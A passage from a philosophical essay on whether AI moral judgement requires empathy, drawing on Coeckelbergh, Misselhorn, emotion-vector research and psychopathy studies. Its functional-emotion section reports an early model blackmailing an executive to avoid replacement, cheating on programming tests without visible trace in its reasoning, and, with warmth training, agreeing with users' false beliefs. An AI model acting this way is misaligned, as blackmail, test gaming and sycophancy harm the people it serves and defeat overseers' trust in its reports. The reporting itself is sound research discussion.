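Empathy also responds poorly to the number of people in need. Prinz cites a 2007 paper by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. In one experiment, people who had earned $5 for filling in a survey could donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. Another group read both and gave only $1.43, so learning how many others were in need apparently made people less generous.

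Bloom also objects that empathy favours people who are close or similar to us. A parole board may hear a prisoner's mother plead for him, but it doesn't meet the people who will suffer if its general policy is wrong. An AI that shared nobody's feelings would not be swayed in this way, though it might still learn the bias from human decisions.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people do better without empathy. The people who read the statistics gave less than half as much as those who read about Rokia. If empathy were the only obstacle to a fair response, they should have given more. With no individual to respond to, they mostly kept their money, and a machine without empathy would also need some other reason to help.

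Defenders of empathy reply that we can correct its faults. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defends a role for empathy when people regulate their empathic reactions, and Peterson considers empathy a virtue with an important but complicated role. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) instead objects to Prinz that moral competence involves more than moral judgement. For example, a board member might correctly condemn the robbery without knowing how to speak to the woman who was robbed.

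Neither Bloom nor Prinz recommends an unfeeling judge. Bloom wants compassion guided by reason. Prinz thinks that moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger, guilt and admiration. If he is right, an AI could do without affective empathy but would still need other feelings to make moral judgements as we do.

### The ideal observer as an adviser

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it with approval. This observer resembles Smith's impartial spectator but is more like a computer. It knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. It has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal.

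Nobody meets this description. An artificial moral advisor, an AI system that people consult on moral questions, might come closer than a human judge in some respects. For example, it could read every parole file in the state, and it would have no relatives in prison to bias its advice.

However, Firth used "dispassionate" to mean only that the observer has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such, for example jealousy or personal hatred. That leaves room for compassion towards anyone who suffers. The theory also seems to need the observer to have some attitudes. The philosopher Jason Kawall explains that, in theories of this kind, actions are right because an ideal observer would have a favourable attitude to them. An observer with no attitudes would approve of nothing. Firth's observer is therefore a good model of impartiality, but an unfeeling machine can fit it only if approval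 can be something other than a feeling.

Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal judge should be passionate, partly because passion provides the motivation to act. This reason applies less to an adviser, who only has to give an opinion and can rely on the parole board for the motivation to act. The board might not listen, though, especially if the adviser's reasoning was utilitarian, which people tend to distrust.

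### Noticing what matters

Firth's observer starts with every fact vividly in mind. A real adviser has to find the few that matter in a long file, and on a care-ethics view, an unfeeling reasoner may fail at this point, before applying any principle. Suppose the shop assistant gives a three-page statement, mostly about how well she is doing, and mentions on the second page that she no longer works evenings. A reader who cared about her would probably wonder why, but a system without feeling might apply excellent principles to a summary that left this detail out.

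Even philosophers who doubt that morality rests on empathy grant experience or feeling some role in it. Kant says that applying moral laws takes judgement "sharpened by experience", partly to tell which cases they apply to. In a later book, he says we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassionate feelings. Prinz accepts that empathy can make some wrongs more salient.

Some evidence also comes from AI. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models' moral reasoning was rated at or above the human level when the morally important features of a case were clear, but below it when they were unclear. The objection would predict this drop, but the study doesn't show that a lack of feeling caused it.

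They may instead have lacked practice. On this view, noticing what matters takes only cognitive empathy and good training. To see why the evening shifts are important, a system has to infer that someone who gives them up after a robbery may be afraid. It can do this without sharing her fear, as a con man does when he looks for a nervous victim. Developers could write cases that bury an important fact in a long file, and correct the system whenever it missed the fact. Newer models may already do better than those in the 2025 study. Feeling can also make people miss things. A board member upset by the shop assistant's fear may skim the paragraph about the prisoner's health.

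Cognitive empathy, the ability to recognize what someone feels without sharing the feeling, is a good answer for familiar kinds of harm. But a con man notices his victim's fear because he is looking for it. A system with cognitive empathy could also recognize fear once it had a reason to look, and in people that reason is often concern. A machine would have to get that reason from training, and the people who write the training cases can include only the harms they have noticed themselves.

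New kinds of harm are harder for an unfeeling system to recognise. The women who gave sexual harassment its name in the 1970s had felt that something was wrong well before they had an accepted principle to appeal to. An unfeeling system might have reached the same conclusion by reasoning, for instance, that the way offices treated women conflicted with a principle of equal respect it already held. But it would first have had to treat the women's discomfort as a sign of injustice when most employers treated it as a private matter. We don't know whether training a system on what people already recognise as wrong would lead it to do that.

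## The case that the appearance or function of emotion is enough

A parole board can't look inside an AI system or a probation officer to see whether either feels anything. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh built on this point in 2010, suggesting that people accept each other as moral beings because of how they appear, so a robot that convincingly appeared to have emotions could enter moral life too.

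### Coeckelbergh's argument from appearances

Coeckelbergh assumes that morality depends on emotions. On the standard accounts, emotions require consciousness, mental states and feelings. Current robots have none of these, and it isn't clear how anyone would find out if a future robot did. Engineers could still program robots to follow rules, but Coeckelbergh thinks such robots would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous, for example in an army.

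Coeckelbergh then considers how people deal with each other. When a colleague apologises, we don't first verify that she feels regret. We see her face, hear her voice, and treat her as sorry. He argues that human morality already relies on appearances like these, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of a robot. Engineers might one day build robots that learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He calls such robots quasi-moral and thinks letting them into our social life would be less of a problem than it first seems.

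Coeckelbergh is right that we never observe another person's feelings directly, but we usually treat appearances as evidence of feeling, not as a substitute for it. If we learn that a colleague rehearsed her apology to keep her job, we trust her less, even though she looked and sounded just as sorry before we found out. Appearances are fairly good evidence with people, because they have bodies like ours and we know from experience what usually causes a shaking voice. They are much weaker evidence with a robot that engineers designed to look sorry, because the design would explain the look whether or not the robot felt sorrow.

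The argument is plausible as a prediction about acceptance. People may well respond to a system they perceive as highly capable of feeling as they would to a caring official. It is less clear that they would have good reason to, because a swindler also appears to care. Coeckelbergh could answer that the swindler is eventually found out, so a robot that kept up the appearance of morality in every situation would have to behave well in every situation. That would give the shop assistant most of what she wants, but she has to decide whether to trust the system after seeing only a few of its responses.

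### Whether emotional robots deceive people

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow objected to the use of robots in elderly care. They argued that people who feel loved by a robot are usually mistaken about what it is, and that we have a duty to see the world as it is. Coeckelbergh replies in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* by dividing the charge of deception into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

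He says a robot without consciousness can't intend anything, so it can't intend to deceive. Its designers can, but they usually just want people to find the robot easy to deal with. He also thinks deception is sometimes harmless, since nobody objects to talking rabbits in children's films. He does see a moral problem when a care home uses robots to reduce human contact, but the problem isn't that the robots intend to deceive.

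People who say a robot's emotions aren't real may mean that the emotions don't come from a living body, but Coeckelbergh doubts that this matters to someone who enjoys the robot's company. They may instead mean that the emotions don't express an inner self. Coeckelbergh replies that the ideal of expressing one's inner self is Romantic and fairly recent, and that Buddhist, Taoist and Confucian thinkers did not rely on the idea of such a self.

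Coeckelbergh rejects a sharp distinction between what a thing is and how it appears, drawing on phenomenology, which studies the world as people experience it. The claim that robots pretend to be something else depends on that distinction. The same robot appears as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give one appearance priority. He adds that a philosopher who tells a man that the robot he loves is only a machine may be as paternalistic as the people who gave it to him.

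Coeckelbergh suggests asking for emotional responses that are appropriate to the situation, whether or not they are authentic. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate as they went along. A friendly face might be enough for a service robot, while a companion would need to seem to have deeper feelings. He says he doesn't know whether it would be good for people's values to change in this way. He advises designers who want people to trust their robots today not to make ones that seem deceptive.

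The comparison with films is weak, because few people make decisions that depend on a cartoon rabbit's affection. Because a system seems to care about her, the shop assistant might tell it that she is afraid. If she then wants to know what will happen to that information, there is a good reason to give the engineers' description of the system priority over its appearance as a companion, because only the engineers' description will help her find out.

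Developers could avoid the charge of deception by telling users plainly that the system feels nothing. Some people would still find its kind words comforting, as they might a novel. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn has an objection that would apply even then.

### Misselhorn on empathy and respect

Misselhorn sets three conditions for empathy. Congruence means the empathiser has a feeling that matches the other person's. Asymmetry means the empathiser has it because the other person does, and not because of the empathiser's own situation. Other-awareness means the empathiser is aware that the feeling is the other person's.

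A board member who feels afraid on hearing the shop assistant's statement may meet all three conditions. A customer who was in the shop during the robbery was also afraid, but for himself, so his fear does not meet the asymmetry condition. Emotional contagion does not meet the other-awareness condition.

A machine could imitate asymmetry and other-awareness quite well. Its sympathetic words could depend on the woman's state and not on its own, and it could correctly describe the fear as hers. But these conditions concern where a feeling comes from and whom it is about, and a machine that only simulates empathy has no feeling. It therefore fails the condition of congruence. Hoffman's looser standard for how closely the feelings must match wouldn't change this, because he still required a feeling.

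This may matter even if the machine gives the same advice as an empathic person would, because, as Misselhorn argues, respect may require someone who really acknowledges another's suffering. The shop assistant may be owed more than a sensible decision and a kind letter. If a machine offers her sympathy, she receives the usual signs of acknowledgement, but nobody has acknowledged her suffering. She might feel better and still have grounds for complaint, much as she would if an official had signed a letter of sympathy without reading her statement.

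The objection is strongest where acknowledgement is a large part of what someone needs, as in nursing or at a victim's hearing. It has less force against a system that estimates the risk of reoffending and leaves the parole board to speak to the victim. It also doesn't show that respect requires feeling something at the time. An official at the end of a long day may feel nothing, yet listen carefully and take her fear seriously, and she would have little reason to feel slighted. Unlike the machine, though, he has been afraid himself and knows what she is talking about. Perhaps respect requires someone who can feel, even if they don't always do so.

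### Emotions defined by what they do

A functionalist would question the claim that nothing inside the machine matches the woman's fear. On this view, an emotion is any internal state with the right causes and effects. Fear, for instance, might be a state that arises from signs of danger and makes a creature more cautious. Coeckelbergh's claim is different because it depends on what an observer sees. The narrative system could write tenderly without having any state that influenced its recommendations as compassion would, or it could have such a state and show no sign of it in its prose.

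Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for states of this kind, which they call functional emotions, in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They listed 171 words for emotions and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming it. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of each one, called an emotion vector.

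The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, even before the model began its reply.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity or subtracting them from it, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to score each activity, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

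In another test, the model played an email assistant at a company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical strength of the model's internal activity, the figure rose to 72 per cent. When they subtracted the same amount, or added "calm", the figure fell to zero. The released version rarely blackmails, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

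The researchers also gave the model programming tasks in which no proper solution could pass all the tests. It cheated in about 5 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on how strongly they subtracted or added the "desperate" vector. In one task, it cheated every time they added the vector, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. This matters for the appearance view because a parole board that judged a system by its prose could miss a state that was changing its decisions.

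Sofroniew and colleagues don't conclude that the model feels anything. They say their work neither answers whether machines are conscious nor depends on the answer. They also describe several differences from human emotion. The model has no heart rate or hormones. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. They also seem to track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings influence the performance.

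The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think this evidence falls short even of functional emotion. In their view, a system with emotions must interpret a situation flexibly and then reorganise how it works as a whole, though it doesn't need a body or conscious feeling. When people become afraid, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. They say that Claude's vectors only influence what it writes, as any other feature of a conversation would. They suspect that the researchers found the model's concept of fear rather than fear itself, partly because each emotion had one consistent pattern in the model, whereas brain activity during human fear varies a great deal.

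The point about consistency is less convincing than the rest. Averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single pattern for fear even if the individual cases varied widely, so some of the consistency may come from the method. The demand for reorganisation is harder to meet. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model may not need a lasting emotional state, because it can use the earlier conversation each time it produces a word. That doesn't show whether fear narrows the model's attention. Researchers could test this by adding the "afraid" vector while a model processes a case file and checking whether it misses more of the facts unrelated to danger.

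A state that did all of this might satisfy Goldenberg and Gross but not Misselhorn, because it could do so without being felt. The shop assistant has a more practical interest in functional emotion. If a state like compassion steadily guided the system's decisions, as Hume's calm passions do in people, it might protect her in cases the rules don't cover.

However, such a state would not necessarily improve the system's judgement. In another test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model gently explained that people remember coincidences and forget the misses. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, the model called the paintings "a profound gift". In general, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Subtracting them made it less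 sycophantic but harsher. Compassion would sometimes mean disappointing the painter for their own good, but the "loving" vector, which came from stories about people who felt loving, seems closer to simple tenderness.

### Training models to sound warm

Developers can also make a model seem caring by training it on friendlier replies. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests how this affects the model's accuracy. The *Nature* version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. The experiments are therefore about appearance, roughly in Coeckelbergh's sense.

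The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals got 4 to 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

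The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11 when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of math and general knowledge, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

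To check whether any training would have reduced accuracy in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the original models, and sometimes more so. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to reduce its accuracy, though less consistently than training it to be warm did.

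Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment should also have included a comparison with unaltered replies. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind and found that the unaltered replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. A small Llama model's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind. They mainly blame the mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual test questions. When they instead used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, warm training hardly changed any model's accuracy on common falsehoods.

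That is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all the errors in the earlier study. But the second experiment by Shi and colleagues also contains evidence against making a model warm all the time. A 125-question test measured whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure from a prompt. After uniformly warm training, the honesty scores of the three models fell from 50 to 27 per cent, from 31 to 22, and from 68 to 55. Another set of models, trained to be warm in emotional conversations, direct about mathematics and firm with users who were wrong, scored 42, 51 and 62 per cent. With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the models with a varied tone did better than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases.

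Warmth and compliance can probably be separated to some extent. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made models sound warmer but harmed their safety less than ordinary warmth training did. A careful developer might produce a system that is both kind and willing to disagree.

Even so, users couldn't tell from a system's kindness whether its developer had taken this care. In the first experiment by Shi and colleagues, warm training raised the Llama model's empathy score on counselling questions from 3.47 to 4.28, while its accuracy on common falsehoods fell. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the content of each reply the same, so the rewriting made their models friendlier without giving them new knowledge, and users would have been wrong to take the friendlier manner as a sign of better judgement.

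Most of these tests used questions with verifiable answers, which moral questions often lack. However, Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also too readily affirm users who ask for personal advice. Suppose the shop assistant tells such a system that she feels hopeless and that nobody would enforce the contact ban. If it sympathises and agrees with her, she may feel understood and then not call the police when the man comes to the shop.

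## What people with reduced empathy show about moral judgement

People who think an AI must feel emotions often cite psychopaths, while those who think reasoning is enough often cite autistic people. Both sides also have to explain how moral judgement changes when a brain injury weakens someone's emotions.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually assess offenders for it using psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which they score from interviews and records. Researchers who study students and other volunteers use questionnaires, so many studies of "psychopathy" are about ordinary people who have somewhat more of these traits than others. Psychopathic people respond less to other people's distress and are worse at recognising sad or frightened faces. But they don't seem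 to have trouble working out what others think when the task has no emotional content, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*.

A psychopath who robs a shop may not see that this is wrong, or may see it and not care. Hume's two arguments lead to different predictions. If moral judgements come from feeling, people who feel little for others should make abnormal moral judgements. If feeling only gives people a motive to act on their judgements, psychopaths could judge as well as anyone and still behave badly.

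### Telling moral wrongs from broken conventions

The best-known evidence that psychopaths judge abnormally comes from the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. Typically, an experimenter tells a child about a girl who pushes another child off a swing at school and asks whether this is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. Most children say it would, because the other child got hurt. When the girl instead wears pyjamas to school, they usually say that would be fine if the teacher allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that most children answer this way by their fourth birthday.

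In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic men answered much as other adults do, but the psychopathic men treated the two kinds of wrong alike. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. If they had thought of morality as just another set of rules, we would expect them to say instead that hitting people was fine with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) mentions another possible reading, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

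Philosophers drew large conclusions from these twenty men. Some argued that psychopaths don't have normal moral concepts, and others that we shouldn't hold them criminally responsible.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out which ones. This meant a prisoner could no longer look good by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he identified the wrong acts, although his IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

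Levy argues that Aharoni and colleagues' result doesn't show moral knowledge. Blair asked his participants what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked theirs to predict what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls sinful without believing that any of them are. A clever prisoner could do the same, and intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the prisoners' answers. Prisoners with more of the emotional features of psychopathy also did somewhat worse, as we would expect if emotion normally helps people with the task.

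*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed from others only in what they knew about society's standards, the traits should have had the same relation to both kinds of answer. The results suggest that they differ both in this knowledge and in their own standards. But the participants were volunteers, and few were probably as psychopathic as Blair's prisoners.

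The task may not measure moral understanding very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which children stopped distinguishing between moral and conventional wrongs when they thought the wrongs were equally serious. There are also clear counterexamples to the idea that permission never matters in morality. Levy notes, for example, that boxers agree to be punched.

It's also unclear how much the task has to do with feeling. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people judge a disgusting act, such as a dinner guest spitting in his water before drinking it, much as they judge a moral wrong. Many thought it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Nichols concluded that strong feelings set some rules apart from mere conventions. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment but also asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent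 of participants said it did, and they were more likely than the others to condemn it even with the host's permission. They may have been judging harm and not just reacting with disgust, and a system without feelings might be able to judge harm too.

### Emotion and the footbridge dilemma

Researchers have also tested the role of feeling with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

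The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. In Greene's theory, the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional reaction against it, which most people's judgement follows. Flipping a switch causes a weaker reaction, so slower, more controlled reasoning about the number of lives can prevail. Greene links deontological judgements mainly to the emotional process and utilitarian judgements mainly to the controlled one. The theory predicts that people with weaker emotional reactions will more often be willing to push.

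*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt. The patients endorsed harming one person to save several unusually often. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, reports that patients with this damage typically give normal answers when a dilemma doesn't involve seriously injuring someone with their own hands. Similar patients also sweat less than other people when they consider dilemmas that do involve this, which suggests that the thought of doing the harm upsets them less.

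Weak emotion alone doesn't seem to produce this pattern, because a 2010 study didn't find it in psychopaths. Maaike Cima and colleagues gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic men. Yet all three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands than from a distance, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups' answers. They concluded that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but don't care.

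A study with only 14 psychopathic men could easily have missed a moderate difference. On average, these men were more willing than the other groups to make the sacrifice in eight of the eleven hands-on dilemmas where it would benefit other people. The dilemmas didn't measure whether the men cared about their answers. The conclusion about whether they cared rests on their crimes and other evidence about their emotions.

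*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and utilitarian answers to these dilemmas was 0.16, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation with less mature moral reasoning was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. People with more psychopathic traits did say that harm mattered less to their moral judgements (a correlation of −0.26). The small overall effect may be an overestimate, because it averaged 0.18 in published samples and only 0.03 in unpublished ones.

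These averages may hide larger effects that cancel out, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. The dilemmas may also miss some effects of psychopathy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that someone can answer them from abstract principles without considering how the victim would feel, and found that psychopathy did affect judgements about causing emotional distress. A psychopath might therefore judge the robbery as most people do but see less wrong with frightening the shop assistant.

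Other studies support the idea that psychopathy affects motivation more than judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted whether they said they would sacrifice someone but not whether they thought doing so was acceptable. In a group of only 32 people, *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* found no link between psychopathic traits and how wrong people thought it was to harm others in everyday situations.

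### Criticisms of the dual-process theory

Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people do, apparently because unfairness provokes them more. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a general change in emotional responsiveness can't easily explain both this result and the patients' answers to the moral dilemmas. It also points out that the game involved real money, whereas the dilemmas only asked what someone ought to do.

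Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and that their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. This supports Greene's link between emotional arousal and refusing to cause harm. It also shows that moral judgement depends on more than the balance between feeling and calculation, since these patients' main difficulties were with memory and imagination.

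Critics also question whether people who would push the man are reasoning as utilitarians or are just less bothered about killing him. Guy Kahane and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who readily endorsed such sacrifices were no more concerned about strangers abroad or future generations than others were, though a utilitarian should be. The model of moral judgement that *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews therefore measures three tendencies separately: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Standard dilemmas mix these tendencies because the answer that saves more lives also breaks a rule and requires action.

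Patients with ventromedial damage also tend to judge people by what happened and overlook what they intended. They may be lenient towards someone who tried to poison a colleague and failed. This narrow focus on results, rather than clearer reasoning without emotion, could partly explain their unusual answers to the footbridge dilemma.

Feeling affects some moral judgements, especially those about harming people directly or frightening them. But people with much weaker feelings for others still make most moral judgements roughly as everyone else does. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support either Hume's followers or Kant's.

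### Autism and conscience

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued against Hume by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Psychologists had described both groups as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious, and some are unusually strict about honesty and fairness. If moral agency required empathy, we would expect neither group to care about morality.

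Kennett drew on autistic adults' own accounts of finding other people baffling and having to work out deliberately how to treat them. An autistic man might not notice that he has offended a friend, but when he finds out, he may be dismayed, want to know exactly what he did wrong, and make a rule so that he doesn't do it again. Kennett thought psychopaths lack this willingness to be moved by reasons. She concluded that the essential moral motive is a concern to do what one has reason to do, as Kant thought, and that a person can have it without much empathy.

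Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children also distinguished the two kinds of wrong in the moral/conventional task, as other children do.

Critics usually reply that Kennett's argument treats two kinds of empathy as one. Autistic people have difficulty mainly with cognitive empathy, while psychopaths mainly lack affective empathy and empathic concern. The man who is dismayed at offending his friend was slow to recognise his friend's feelings, but he evidently cares about him. If so, he is a poor example of someone who is moral without feeling.

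In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors now include under autism, and 18 other adults. Those with Asperger syndrome were worse at identifying what the people in the photographs felt, but reported as much emotional response as the others did. In a much larger questionnaire study in 2022, Ido Shalev and colleagues found an association between an autism diagnosis and having more emotional than cognitive empathy. Both studies relied on people's reports of their own feelings, which may be inaccurate.

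Many autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing their own feelings that also occurs in non-autistic people. People with alexithymia are more inclined to accept sacrificing one person to save several, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* attributes this to weaker concern for the victim. In 2016, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found that autistic adults answered such dilemmas much as other people did, apparently because two tendencies cancelled out. Alexithymia made them more willing to accept the sacrifice, while their autistic traits made them less willing because the situation distressed them.

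The difficulty autistic people have with cognitive empathy may be partly mutual. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that non-autistic people are also bad at understanding autistic people. A test of how well autistic people read non-autistic faces doesn't measure how well non-autistic people read autistic faces.

Kennett could answer that concern for others doesn't explain everything, because some of the people she discusses seem to care about rules and consistency for their own sake, not only to prevent harm. But the philosopher Victoria McGeer replied in 2008 that a passion for order is also a feeling, just as followers of Hume say that Kant's respect for the moral law is one. The autism research is therefore good evidence that someone can be a moral agent with poor cognitive empathy, but much weaker evidence that someone can be one without caring about anything.

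### What carries over to AI

Because a language model learns from human writing, it is more like Levy's anthropologist than like any of these patients. Its training text probably includes many discussions of trolley and footbridge cases and many remarks about why it is wrong to hurt people. If it answers that pushing a child off a swing would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, that shows it has learned how people use moral words. The same answer from a four-year-old tells us more, because the child hasn't read what adults have written about the question. We would need other evidence to find out whether the model's answer reflects anything that guides its behaviour.

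The brain-injury studies are hard to apply to machines for a different reason. Patients injured as adults spent years learning about right and wrong with normal emotions, and they may still rely on what they learned. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were sixteen months old. Unlike most people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, as if they had never properly learned the rules. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that people may need emotion more to learn morality than to apply it.

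A language model learns differently, from what people have written about the guilt and pity they felt. It may acquire the results of those feelings without having them, or writing may leave out too much, since people seldom explain what everyone around them can already feel. We can't learn which is true from studies of patients, because every patient grew up among people with feelings and had at least some of their own.

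Psychopaths are a limited comparison for an AI that feels nothing, because they feel little for others but still have feelings and wants of their own. Nobody has found a person who feels nothing and tested their moral judgement. We therefore can't infer from psychopaths' crimes that an unfeeling AI would behave as they do, or from their mostly normal answers to moral questions that it would judge as well as they do.

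The footbridge studies also don't show that an unfeeling AI would be utilitarian. People with ventromedial damage answer using what remains of a human mind, and an AI doesn't have those same parts. The rule system in the parole example has no feelings, but it would never deny one prisoner release to deter robberies elsewhere unless its rules required it.

Despite these differences, research on psychopathic people helps show how much an AI's moral answers can prove. Psychopathic people often do great harm, yet their answers to moral questions differ only slightly from everyone else's. If good answers are weak evidence of good conduct even in humans, whose minds are broadly alike, we have no reason to think they are stronger evidence in a machine, whether or not it can feel.

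The evidence also suggests that some people with little affective empathy can tell right from wrong. An AI might therefore be able to make sound moral judgements without sharing people's feelings, though the evidence doesn't show that this is possible.

The autistic adults Kennett describes are a more encouraging model for AI, because they show that deliberate reasoning can make up for poor intuition about other people. But an autistic man who asks what he did to upset his friend already wants to treat that friend well, and an AI would also need a motive to treat people well.

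## Proposed tests of whether an AI shares human values

Researchers often say that AI should share human values without explaining what would count as success. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles on value alignment, which broadly means making AI systems act according to human values. They found that definitions of the term were "diverse and often shallow", and that some articles gave none. The research on psychopathy shows that people can give good moral answers and still behave badly, so it matters whether a test examines what a system says, what it does or why it does it.

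### Moral answers that sound human

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine could show intelligence by answering typed questions so well that the questioner couldn't tell it from a person. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to morality in 2000. In their moral Turing test, the conversation is limited to moral questions, and the machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The test is appealing because people can run it without first settling whether Kant or the utilitarians were right, and the judges don't have to agree about the answers.

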